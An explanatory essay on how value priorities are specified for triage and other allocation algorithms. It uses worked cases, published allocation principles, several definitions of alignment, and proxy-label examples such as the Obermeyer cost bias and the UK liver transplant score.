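# Specifying human values for triage and other high-stakes algorithmic decisions

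## What an allocation algorithm has to be told about values

Triage is sorting patients by priority when not all of them can be treated at once. Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier (2011), in *Emergency department triage*, trace the word to the French *trier*, which once referred to sorting farm produce. Following an earlier definition, they list three conditions for triage: some scarcity, a brief assessment of each patient by a health worker, and an established plan that turns the assessment into a priority. Scarcity here means only that not everyone who needs a treatment, a bed or a place in an ambulance can have it immediately, as in a crowded emergency department on an ordinary evening.

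Software now carries out parts of a triage plan. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options for a human, who may or may not keep the final say. Whoever builds one has to decide whose claim comes first. A value specification states explicitly which priorities and trade-offs the system should apply. A system without one still applies priorities, but nobody has written them down.

### Two casualties and one seat

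Suppose a helicopter has one free seat and two casualties are waiting at an aid post. The sergeant is 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of survival if he stays and 60 per cent if he flies. The private is 20 and has a 50 per cent chance if he stays and 90 per cent if he flies. If they survive, the sergeant can expect to live about 30 more years and the private about 60. These figures are invented for illustration.

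Suppose a medical flight has one free seat, and two clinicians agree on the prognosis of the two patients who need it. A sergeant has a 0.6 chance of surviving if flown and 0.1 if not, and would live another 30 years after surviving. For a private, the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, and survival would bring another 60 years. One clinician counts survivors and sends the sergeant, because that gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 expected survivors, while sending the private gives 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. The other counts years of life and sends the private, because that gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 57 expected years, while sending the sergeant gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 48. No scan or blood test would settle this, because the clinicians disagree only about what to count. The seat adds 50 percentage points to the sergeant's chance of survival and 40 to the private's, so for anyone who weighs expected benefit, the choice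 depends on how much more the private's survival counts than the sergeant's. The private goes if that ratio is above 1.25, and the sergeant goes if it is below. Software needs this ratio, or an equivalent, to make the choice by weighing benefits.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, make the same distinction for language models that advise patients on whether to seek emergency care. They separate the probability that a patient needs such care from the utility judgment, which is how bad each possible mistake would be relative to the others. They note that two clinicians can agree on the probability and still recommend different actions. Better diagnosis can resolve a disagreement about probabilities, but someone with the standing to decide has to settle a disagreement about values.

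An allocation system has four parts: a prediction of what will happen to each patient under each possible action, a valuation of those outcomes, a rule that turns the two into an action, and a human who receives the output and may carry it out, change it or ignore it.

The decision rule has to be specified separately from the valuation, because the same predictions and valuations can be used with different rules. One rule picks the action with the highest expected value, another holds a lottery, and a third forbids taking a place away from a patient who already has it, even if doing so would increase the total expected value. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) includes a case of the third kind among its 62 triage scenarios. A rural ambulance crew has loaded a man wounded in a shop shooting when they learn that the shop's clerk, in equally serious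 condition, is still inside, and that the man in the ambulance is the robber who shot the clerk. The ambulance holds one patient. Since one life is at stake either way, the choice depends on whether the crew may unload someone already in their care, and perhaps on whether a robber has a weaker claim than his victim. Hu and colleagues treat such leanings as decision-maker attributes, which are measured tendencies in how someone makes hard choices, and call the first "continuing care" and the second "moral desert".

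The human's role depends on how much the software decides. *ATRACT* (2026), a proposal for a battlefield triage system, has the software grade injuries as low, mild or severe and keeps the final decision under human oversight. These grades do not set the order of evacuation. A medic who sends the severe cases first supplies the valuation and the rule, and another medic might supply different ones. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) recommends that trials test the software together with the people who use it, since the result depends on both. Turek, in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as the human's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. DARPA is the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and the programme concerns battlefield triage. DARPA (2022) defines difficult decisions as those where "trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists", and where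 time is short and values conflict.

### The principles on offer

Most of the candidate valuations have long had names, and *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) is the standard statement of them. It sets out eight principles and says an allocator cannot avoid them by appealing to "medical need", because there are "no value-free medical criteria". For example, biology determines a patient's prognosis after a transplant, but whether a better prognosis gives the patient a stronger claim is an ethical question. The table applies each principle to the two casualties.

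| Principle | What it favours | Who gets the seat | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | Whoever has the worst prospects without treatment | The sergeant | Exclude |
| Most lives | The largest number of survivors | The sergeant | Include |
| Most life-years | The largest total of years still to live | The private | Include |
| Equal chances (lottery) | Nobody in particular | Whoever wins the toss | Include |
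| Priority to the young | Those who have had the least life | The private | Include |
| First come, first served | Whoever arrived earlier | Whoever reached the aid post first | Exclude |
| Instrumental value | People whose survival will help others | Depends on their duties | Include only in some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | People who have already given or risked something | Depends on their past | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

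The sergeant should be evacuated first under two largely unrelated principles, treating the sickest first and maximizing expected survivors, so watching a clinician choose him would not reveal which one the clinician holds. Distinguishing them requires a second case. Suppose the sergeant's chance of survival with evacuation is 30 per cent instead of 60. He should still go first if the sickest has priority, but evacuating him first now yields 0.8 expected survivors, compared with 1.0 for evacuating the private first, so the private should go first if the aim is to maximize survivors.

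The phrase "maximise benefit" is similarly ambiguous, because benefit can be counted in lives or in years of life. A hospital that writes only this phrase into its policy has not specified its values. Persad and colleagues compare saving one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, with saving three 70-year-olds, who could live only 10 years each. Saving the three saves more lives but only half as many years of life, and they call the right answer unclear. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, notes that someone must still make this choice under a well-known pandemic framework in which hospitals are meant to maximise benefits.

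Persad and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough and that a just system has to combine several. Their system gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, and it also uses prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and instrumental value. Its most contentious feature is that it excludes treating the sickest first. They argue that treating the sickest patient now makes sense only if the shortage will soon pass. If the shortage persists, rescuing that patient harms another who is a little healthier today but will be just as ill next month. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other writers dispute their positions in many ways.

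Many of the people who would have to live with the rule also support treating the sickest first. *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, found that 33.1 per cent of 166 physicians chose this as the most important principle for allocating a donated organ. Another 33.1 per cent preferred a combination of principles, and 14.5 per cent chose survival. Among 274 lay people, 55.1 per cent put the sickest first. This support does not answer the argument about persistent shortage, but it does mean that a designer who adopts the philosophers' list will give many users a system whose ranking they think is wrong.

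### What published frameworks name, and how far physicians agree

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted many institutions to write down their priorities. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* (Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 83 articles on triage in epidemics and found 30 that stated their ethical principles, though only 12 of these described an actual ethical framework. Stewardship, which in this literature mostly means helping the greatest number to survive, appeared in 20 of the 30. Other principles were equity (17), the duty to provide care (13), trust (10), distributive fairness (8), reciprocity (5), equality (4) and a duty to plan (2). Articles also named procedural values, including openness and transparency (14), reasonableness (12), inclusiveness (7), accountability (5) and responsiveness (4).

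These counts show little more than what institutions think worth mentioning. The articles used different terms, which the reviewers had to sort under common headings. More seriously, a list has no weights. Naming both stewardship and equity does not specify how many expected survivors to give up for a more equal distribution, and an algorithm needs that trade-off specified. There was also little public input. Expert panels wrote most of the criteria, and Fiest and colleagues found only four studies that had asked the public to rank them. In all four, people favoured patients most likely to survive.

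The protocols often contain an implicit weight in the form of a threshold. Of the 29 protocols that worked as step-by-step algorithms, 18 excluded patients by their SOFA score, a measure of how badly the organs are failing, and ten of those excluded patients who scored above 11. In studies of patients above that threshold, hospital mortality ranged from 0 to 59 per cent, so about four in ten survived even in the worst group. Such a cut-off looks like a medical finding, but it is also a judgment that at those odds the bed should go to somebody else.

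Physicians disagree even when they follow the same written guidance. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, Ramos, Perondi and colleagues (2016) gave nine senior physicians forty case descriptions based on real patients at a large hospital in São Paulo. The physicians used a professional society's guidelines to place each patient in one of four priority classes for intensive care. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51, and the median agreement between pairs of physicians was 49 per cent. The physicians also answered four fixed questions about each patient, on the kind of care requested, other illnesses, everyday functioning and prognosis, and a program worked out the class from their answers. Agreement between the resulting classes was higher, with a kappa of 0.61 and a median of 64 per cent.

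The program applied the same rule to every physician's answers, so any remaining disagreement must have come from how each physician read the patient. The physicians agreed least about prognosis, with a median kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.74 or more for the other questions. Some bedside disagreements that seem to be about values are therefore about prognosis, and a hospital cannot remove them by writing down its values. Nine physicians are a small sample, but the design separates these two sources of disagreement, which a simple opinion survey cannot do.

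Ramos and colleagues also asked physicians whether they would admit each patient, once with beds available and once for the last free bed. With beds available, the physicians would have admitted 67.1 per cent of the cases that the program put in the lowest class. For the last bed, they would have admitted 16.8 per cent of the lowest class and 83.7 per cent of the highest. Actual admissions differed far less between the classes. Among 603 real requests at the same hospital, 65.2 per cent of patients in the highest class got a bed, as did 52.5 per cent of those in the lowest. The doctors deciding those requests never saw the program's classes, and real wards differ from case descriptions in many ways. Still, a designer who copied the physicians' answers about the case descriptions would build a much stricter system than one who copied the admissions.

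### The steps of specification

Specifying values takes seven steps. The order matters because each step builds on the one before it, though later steps often require returning to earlier ones.

1. Choose the alignment target, meaning the person, group, protocol or set of priorities that the system is to match. Without a target, a good score for "alignment" shows only that the system agrees with whoever supplied the test cases.
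2. Choose the outcome to predict. If nobody does so deliberately, a convenient proxy fills the gap, as in a case that *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes, where an algorithm used past spending in place of need and underestimated the needs of Black patients.
3. Set the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. A system with no stated ratio acts on an implicit one, and Yamin and colleagues found that this default varies between language models and even between settings of the same model.
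4. Elicit values from the people with a stake in the decision. Designers who guess instead will tend to build in their own values, and they will miss differences like those in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), where some people let a single feature settle hard choices between kidney patients and others found that difficult.
5. Combine the differing values into one rule. A policy that merely lists stewardship next to equity leaves the collision between them to whoever is on shift.
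6. Make the system follow the rule, and measure whether it does. Otherwise the specification may describe a system that does not exist: Yamin and colleagues told two Claude models how to weigh the errors, and the models moved in the requested direction but generally not as far as requested.
7. Obtain approval, and revise the rule when circumstances or values change. Where this step is missing, experts can decide who gets treatment without answering to the people affected, much as a committee in the 1940s gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians with no public input.

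## What "aligned" can mean, and to whom

The first step in specifying values is to choose the alignment target, and much of the research on alignment skips it. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used people's preferences as a stand-in for them (cited in Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*). McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 papers and found that definitions varied widely and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. Two triage systems can therefore both be called "aligned" and still prioritise different patients.

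*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes software for comparing language models set to different values. In a case from the paper, a car has hit a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries, and there is one treatment slot. A model with no target values selected the thief for treatment first because of his injuries. When the same model was set to give high weight to moral desert, it selected the bystander first, and its output gave the bystander's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

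Doctors argue about real cases of this kind, such as a terror attack in which the attacker is among the wounded. The conventional view, as summarised in BioEdge's *Terrorism and triage*, is that doctors should treat the worst injured first, even if that is the attacker. Gold and Strous object in *Second thoughts about who is first* that such neutrality can lead to injustice.

### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

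Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. In triage, suppose a medic tells the software to put the worst injured first. Software that follows this instruction literally gives priority to a dying patient whom no treatment can save. The medic meant the worst injured among those who can still benefit, so software that follows the medic's intention passes that patient over.

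Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. If the medic's records show that he tends to leave thieves until last, a system that matches his revealed preferences will do the same, even if he is ashamed of the habit. Informed preferences are those he would have if he were rational and knew the facts. He might drop the habit after seeing the records, but he might also stand by it. Gabriel notes, following Hume, that a person can reason clearly, have full information and still want to harm someone.

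Interests are whatever is objectively good for a person. Both casualties have an interest in the slot, so a system that serves interests still needs a principle for weighing one person's claim against another's. Gabriel's last category, values, supplies such principles. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this.

Gabriel gives several reasons to be cautious about revealed preferences, which often appeal to designers because hospitals already hold records of past choices. Many different sets of priorities fit the same behaviour, and behaviour reveals little about situations people rarely face, including emergencies. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want less than they are entitled to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough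 for robust alignment. The most serious problem is that a record of what people chose cannot establish that they chose well, and more data would not change this.

Gabriel draws these distinctions mainly for one person directing one system. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research in general has focused on a single human operator. Triage involves at least a clinician, several patients and an institution responsible for the result, so a definition of alignment must also specify whose instructions, preferences or values count. The literature contains at least six definitions.

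### Matching a protocol, or a stated set of utilities

Under the most familiar definition, an aligned system agrees with a protocol or with expert consensus. A hospital or professional body sets the standard. Evaluators count how often the system assigns the same priority as the protocol or an expert panel, and usually report under-triage and over-triage separately. When experts agree for good reasons, a system that disagrees with them is probably wrong.

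Hard cases are difficult to score. Turek points out in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that conventional evaluation depends on human agreement to supply the right answers. Pairs of senior physicians in São Paulo typically agreed on only about half of their cases. Evaluators sometimes set disputed cases aside. Following an earlier study, Yamin and colleagues left 384 of 960 cases out of their main analysis because physicians were unsure whether those patients needed an emergency department immediately. They included the cases in a second analysis, but a developer who reports only the first kind of score has not shown how the system handles patients over whom experts disagree. Consensus can also be mistaken. If Gold and Strous are right about attackers and victims, a system that matches the conventional view perfectly is still unjust.

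Yamin and colleagues propose a second definition, decision-analytic alignment, which means bringing recommendations into line with explicit decision objectives, stated as a set of utilities. They argue that no single set is correct everywhere, since different trade-offs may be reasonable in a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic, and they leave the choice to local clinicians. To measure this alignment, evaluators give the system a trade-off, infer from its decisions which trade-off it applied, and compare the two. They repeat this for several trade-offs because a system whose decisions don't depend on the given trade-off may still match one by chance.

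In the thief case, suppose the slot raises the thief's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and the bystander's by 25. The thief goes first unless the bystander's survival counts more than 1.6 times as much as the thief's. If a hospital weights the two equally, its system treats the thief first, and if it counts the bystander double, its system treats the bystander first. Both systems are perfectly aligned in the decision-analytic sense, because that definition requires only that a system follow its utilities, whether or not anyone should have chosen them.

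Utilities also fit some moral views better than others. Gabriel suggests that systems trained to maximise a quantity will be easier to align with theories that judge acts by their outcomes than with rights, which rule out certain acts whatever the total benefit. A rule against unloading a patient already in the ambulance works like a right. Designers would probably do better to add it as a separate constraint than to try to approximate it with a utility.

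### Matching a population that disagrees with itself

A third definition takes a population's aggregated preferences as the target. The best-known attempt concerned self-driving cars. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Awad and colleagues collected judgments from hundreds of thousands of people about what such a car should do in a moral dilemma, and how other researchers used the data to model individual and aggregated preferences. Evaluators can measure this kind of alignment by checking how often the system's choice matches that of the majority or the aggregated model.

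Someone first has to choose whose views to count, since residents, patients and taxpayers might each give a different answer about the thief. Gabriel also warns that people have preferences about how others behave, some of them malicious, and that counting these automatically can restrict other people's freedom or happiness. A vote on the thief would mix considered views about desert with plain dislike of thieves, with no way to separate the two in the tally. The thief would also probably be outvoted.

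Averaging is only one response to disagreement. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a system can represent differing values, and each leads to a different triage tool.

An Overton-pluralistic system presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If the doctor asked about the thief, the system would say that severity favours treating him first and that some people think the bystander's conduct gives the bystander a stronger claim. Evaluators could compare its output with a list of reasonable answers from a survey. Such a system works as an adviser, but it cannot fill the slot by itself. Someone must also decide which answers are reasonable, and a list that is too inclusive produces false balance.

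A steerable system answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, as the model in *ALIGN* did when Ravichandran and colleagues set it to high moral desert. Evaluators score how faithfully the answers reflect the setting, but someone must first decide which settings to allow. A hospital might let clinicians adjust the system's caution but block any setting that ranks patients by ethnicity.

A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as the population does, and evaluators test this by comparing the two distributions. If 70 per cent of people would treat the thief first, the system chooses him in 70 per cent of such cases. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind uses such as simulating a population's survey answers, and they caution that this randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

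A triage system that reproduced the split in public opinion would amount to a weighted lottery, and its choices would match fewer people's views than a simple majority rule would. If 70 per cent of the public would treat the thief, a system that always does so matches the view of a randomly chosen member of the public 70 per cent of the time. A system that reproduces the split matches that person's view only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A hospital might still choose the lottery for its fairness, because it gives the minority view some influence.

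### Matching one decision-maker, by choices or by reasons

DARPA's In the Moment programme uses a fourth definition, in which software is aligned with a particular trusted decision-maker. Researchers measure that person's attributes and compare them with the software's to produce an alignment score. DARPA says these attributes might include how someone responds to time pressure and which principles they use to prioritise care. It rejects "one-size-fits-all risk values" for the programme because combat situations and what the commander wants both change quickly.

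Turek compares the approach with medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the edge of an organ, so evaluators check whether the software's outline falls within the spread of outlines that experts drew. If some trusted medics would treat the thief and others the bystander, either choice would pass this kind of test, but only one would match what the medic on duty would do.

Alignment scores need a baseline, which is the score of a system given no target. Without a target, the language models that Ravichandran and colleagues tested scored 50 per cent on nearly every attribute. A model that always gave the same answer would also score 50 per cent if half the targets were high on the attribute and half were low.

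The main objection is that a patient's priority then depends on whose profile the software has loaded. Patients already face this with human doctors, whose judgments differ from one shift to the next. Software could make it worse by applying one person's leanings to thousands of patients, so the choice of the trusted person needs its own justification. Gabriel raises the same problem for any system that learns from a moral expert, because someone has to identify the expert first.

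People and software can also make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose the ambulance crew carried the thief in first. A medic treats him because of his injuries, and the software selects him because he arrived earlier. Their choices may well differ for the next patient.

Keswani and colleagues want to exclude such accidental agreement. Their concept, cognitive alignment, requires the system to reason as its user would with enough time and information, and to report that reasoning truthfully. The first requirement resembles Gabriel's informed preferences. A medic who is furious with the thief but would treat him on calm reflection wants software that follows the calmer judgment.

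Reasoning is harder to measure than choices. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence, including users' own reports, records of which information they look up first, eye-tracking, and test cases that change one feature the user called important. Hegemann and colleagues offer a 13-item questionnaire on whether users think a system understands their values and acts on them. The questionnaire measures perception, so a system that gives a persuasive but false account of itself could score well.

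The truthfulness requirement is currently the harder one to meet. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Barez and colleagues showing that the written reasoning of language models often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. Anyone can inspect the workings of simpler models, but many of these models add up weighted features, whereas people in interviews often described rules with thresholds, such as considering a second feature only once the first passes a certain level.

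Alignment may not require a perfect match. According to Keswani and colleagues, Borders and colleagues found that military medics would delegate triage to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured patients from their own group. Averaging all such differences into one score would hide the fact that a small difference on one attribute can matter more than a large one on another. Nobody has established whether people would tolerate a difference in the weight given to a thief's conduct.

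Some critics reply that trust should rest on performance, and that the process behind it matters much less. This is persuasive for weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day. It helps little with the thief, because people who disagree about whom to treat also disagree about what counts as good performance. A better objection is that users can reason badly, and a system that shares its user's prejudice and openly discloses it still counts as cognitively aligned.

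### Conforming to principles from a fair procedure

Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not solve the problem of alignment. Reasonable people would still disagree, and evidence and argument alone would probably not persuade them. Building one group's theory into a powerful technology would then impose that group's values on everyone else. He therefore calls for a fair process for choosing principles. This leads to the sixth definition, under which a system is aligned if it follows the principles that such a process produces.

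He considers three procedures. The first looks for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons, and his leading candidate is human rights. If the right to health care does not depend on good behaviour, this approach points towards treating the thief. The second uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance and asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. People who might turn out to be either casualty would probably prefer a rule based on need, though some might favour the bystander to encourage others to step in. The third, social choice, combines individual views by voting or a similar method, so it has many of the same difficulties as aggregating preferences.

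To evaluate this kind of alignment, auditors check whether the procedure was fair, including who took part, and then separately check whether the system follows the result. Gabriel adds that people should still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

Vague principles are dangerous because people can agree on them and still disagree about what to do. Gabriel discusses a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness. A doctor who treats the thief and a doctor who refuses could both endorse fairness, so this agreement is too vague to decide who gets a treatment slot. Too few of the people affected had a part in it, since the largest share of the documents came from companies, and several regions, including Africa and South America, had little representation.

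### The thief case under all six definitions

The table uses the survival figures given above, on which the thief gains more from the slot.

| Definition | Choice that counts as aligned | Where there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol or expert consensus | The thief, if the protocol ranks by severity | The protocol is silent, or the experts are split |
| Stated utilities (decision-analytic) | The thief at equal weights; the bystander if that survival counts more than 1.6 times as much | Nobody has stated whether conduct changes the weights |
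| Aggregated preferences | Whichever patient the population favours | Nobody has chosen the population or asked it |
| One trusted decision-maker | Whichever patient that person would treat | Two trusted people share the decision and disagree |
| The user's reasoning (cognitive) | The patient the user would choose on reflection, for the user's reasons and with a truthful account of them | The user has no settled view |
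| Principles from a fair procedure | Probably the thief, if the principles rest on need | The procedure has not taken place, or it produced only words like "fairness" |

Depending on the inputs, a system that always treats the thief could count as aligned under all six definitions. The choice of test cases also matters, as it did with the sergeant and the private. If the bystander had the worse injuries, the bystander would have priority on both severity and desert, and we could not use the case to tell most of the targets apart.

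### Whether a fixed specification can be enough

All six definitions assume that someone can state or record the target and then hold a system to it. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed specification is enough to keep a system aligned as it grows more capable, works more independently and faces new situations. It gives three reasons. First, data about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose. Second, human values are plural, and some cannot be measured on a common scale, so no set of weights between them is correct. Third, a system changes the world it operates in, which may change what the concepts in its specification mean.

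A triage system could run into the last problem quickly. Suppose it ranks patients by the severity recorded in their notes. Clinicians who learn this may start to describe their patients as sicker, and after a while the recorded severity would partly measure how much a clinician wants a bed for the patient.

Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Gathering more data about choices does not help if the data contain conflicts that have no correct resolution. Keeping several objectives separate only postpones the conflict until the system has to act, and the objectives may have changed meaning by then. He claims to prove only that the known remedies fail, not that every fixed specification must.

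People can revise a specification, as hospitals already do with their protocols, and McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction but not enough. In his view, a specification becomes dangerous once it is closed, meaning that it has stopped responding to the activity it governs, and periodic retraining just replaces one closed specification with a newer one. He wants systems whose values, and the concepts behind them, develop continuously through interaction with people. He concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable, and that such values might drift away from human ones or be manipulated.

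For triage, the reply is stronger than he allows. The gap between facts and values counts against a hospital that copies its doctors' past choices and calls the result ethical. It counts much less against a hospital whose board openly adopts a rule, because the board is making a value judgment and can defend it. The argument from plural values does show that no calculation will find the correct weight for the thief's conduct. But someone still has to choose a weight, and if it is published, people can at least challenge it.

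Keeping a triage system's values fixed between revisions even has a benefit. Two patients who arrive a week apart with the same condition have reason to expect the same rule, but a system whose values shifted continuously could treat them differently without anyone having decided that it should.

Spizzirri himself says that closed specification is often adequate for tools limited to one task and monitored from outside. Triage software that advises a clinician fits this description. Software that assigned beds across a region without anyone checking its decisions would be much closer to the autonomous systems that worry him. The practical lesson is to fix the rule for a stated period, watch how it changes behaviour on the wards, and make someone responsible for reconsidering it.

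### Which definition suits which decision

Where a settled protocol exists, agreement with it is the sensible standard. Yamin and colleagues note that protocols for stroke and sepsis already allow for false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies, and patients benefit from consistent treatment. Stated utilities also help by specifying for the software how many false alarms the protocol allows. Individual matching would be a mistake here because it would bring back the variation the protocol is meant to remove.

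Contested decisions about public allocation, such as who receives a donated organ or the last intensive care bed, should follow principles from a fair procedure, because the people affected did not choose the clinician on duty and may not share that clinician's values. Surveys of the public can inform the procedure, but the objections to raw preferences are a reason not to let a survey decide the matter. Designers can then translate the resulting principles into utilities and constraints that software can apply.

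A personal delegate is software that stands in for one person, such as a medic who cannot attend to everyone at once, and that person is the natural target for alignment. Matching the person's choices may be enough for routine decisions, but cognitive alignment is worth the extra effort when the person will have to explain and answer for what the software did. The delegate should have no more discretion than the person has. If a hospital forbids its medics to rank patients by conduct, a medic who thinks the thief should wait cannot pass that preference on to the software.

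## Choosing the outcome the system predicts

Once a hospital has decided whose priorities a system should match, designers have to choose what it predicts. A prediction model learns from past patient records, each with a label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict for new patients. The label could be death within 30 days, years of life after an operation or money spent on care, and each would rank patients differently. If the label is survival to discharge, a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old who leave hospital alive count equally, so whoever picked that label has prioritized the number of lives saved over the years of life saved, perhaps without noticing.

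Records often lack the quantity that matters, so designers use a measurable substitute, called a proxy. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the gap between the two a "target-construct mismatch". The target is what the model predicts, and the construct is what people wanted to know. A proxy may measure something other than the construct, cover too short a period, or reproduce past decisions. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs do, although public communications about the UK's liver score focus on the inputs.

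### Spending in place of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and extra attention from nurses. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3 per cent automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

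The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients, so the gap did not depend only on which diagnoses doctors had recorded.

As a forecast of spending, the algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Whatever the causes, a more accurate forecast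 of spending would have reproduced this gap more closely.

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
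| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. This trade-off might not suit a programme meant to cut costs, but it is the right one for a programme meant to look after the sickest. The paper's better-known figure, a rise in the share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. None of the new labels raised the share that much.

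Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. By their measure, Black patients originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

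Chronic conditions are also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor collects fewer diagnoses, so this label may still understate the needs of people with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most from the programme, and all three labels rely on this assumption. A very ill patient whom extra appointments cannot help would rank high on any of the three labels.

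### A benefit that stops at five years

The UK's liver scheme predicts benefit directly, but only over a five-year period. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, has matched livers from brain-dead donors to named adults on a national list. The most urgent cases come first, and the Transplant Benefit Score ranks most of the others. Before then, a liver went to a local transplant centre, which gave it to the patient in greatest need. The expected results of the change, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, were more years of life from the livers available and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

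The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list, and a second predicts survival with the particular liver on offer. As NHS Blood and Transplant defines it, the score is the difference between the areas under the two survival curves over five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

Here S₁(t) is the chance of being alive t years after the transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance of being alive after t years without it. The area under a survival curve is the expected number of years lived, so the score is the number of years a patient can expect to gain from the transplant within the next five.

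Two hypothetical patients, whose survival times we know exactly, illustrate the effect of the limit. The older patient would survive 1 year without a transplant and 5 years with one, a gain of 4 years. The younger patient would survive 3 years without a transplant and 33 years with one, a gain of 30 years.

| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
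| First five | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | The older patient |
| First ten | 5 − 1 = 4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | The younger patient |
| All | 5 − 1 = 4 | 33 − 3 = 30 | The younger patient |

The order changes when the horizon is longer than seven years. If the younger patient were also a year from death and still stood to gain 30 years, both patients would have a five-year score of 4. For anyone who would live at least five years after the operation, the capped gain is five minus the years they have left without it, so years after the fifth don't affect the score.

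Much the same happens in the real scheme. According to Narayanan and colleagues, about 85 per cent of recipients survive five years, so expected survival after a transplant is roughly 4.5 of the five years for most groups. The second model therefore hardly affects the ranking, and the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without a liver. The designers had presented survival after transplant as the main reason for replacing the old system. They appear to have chosen five years because data for that period were readily available and data from longer follow-up were not.

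A patient group had warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It pointed out that the cap understates what younger patients gain, and that long waits harm their careers and families as well as their health. In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

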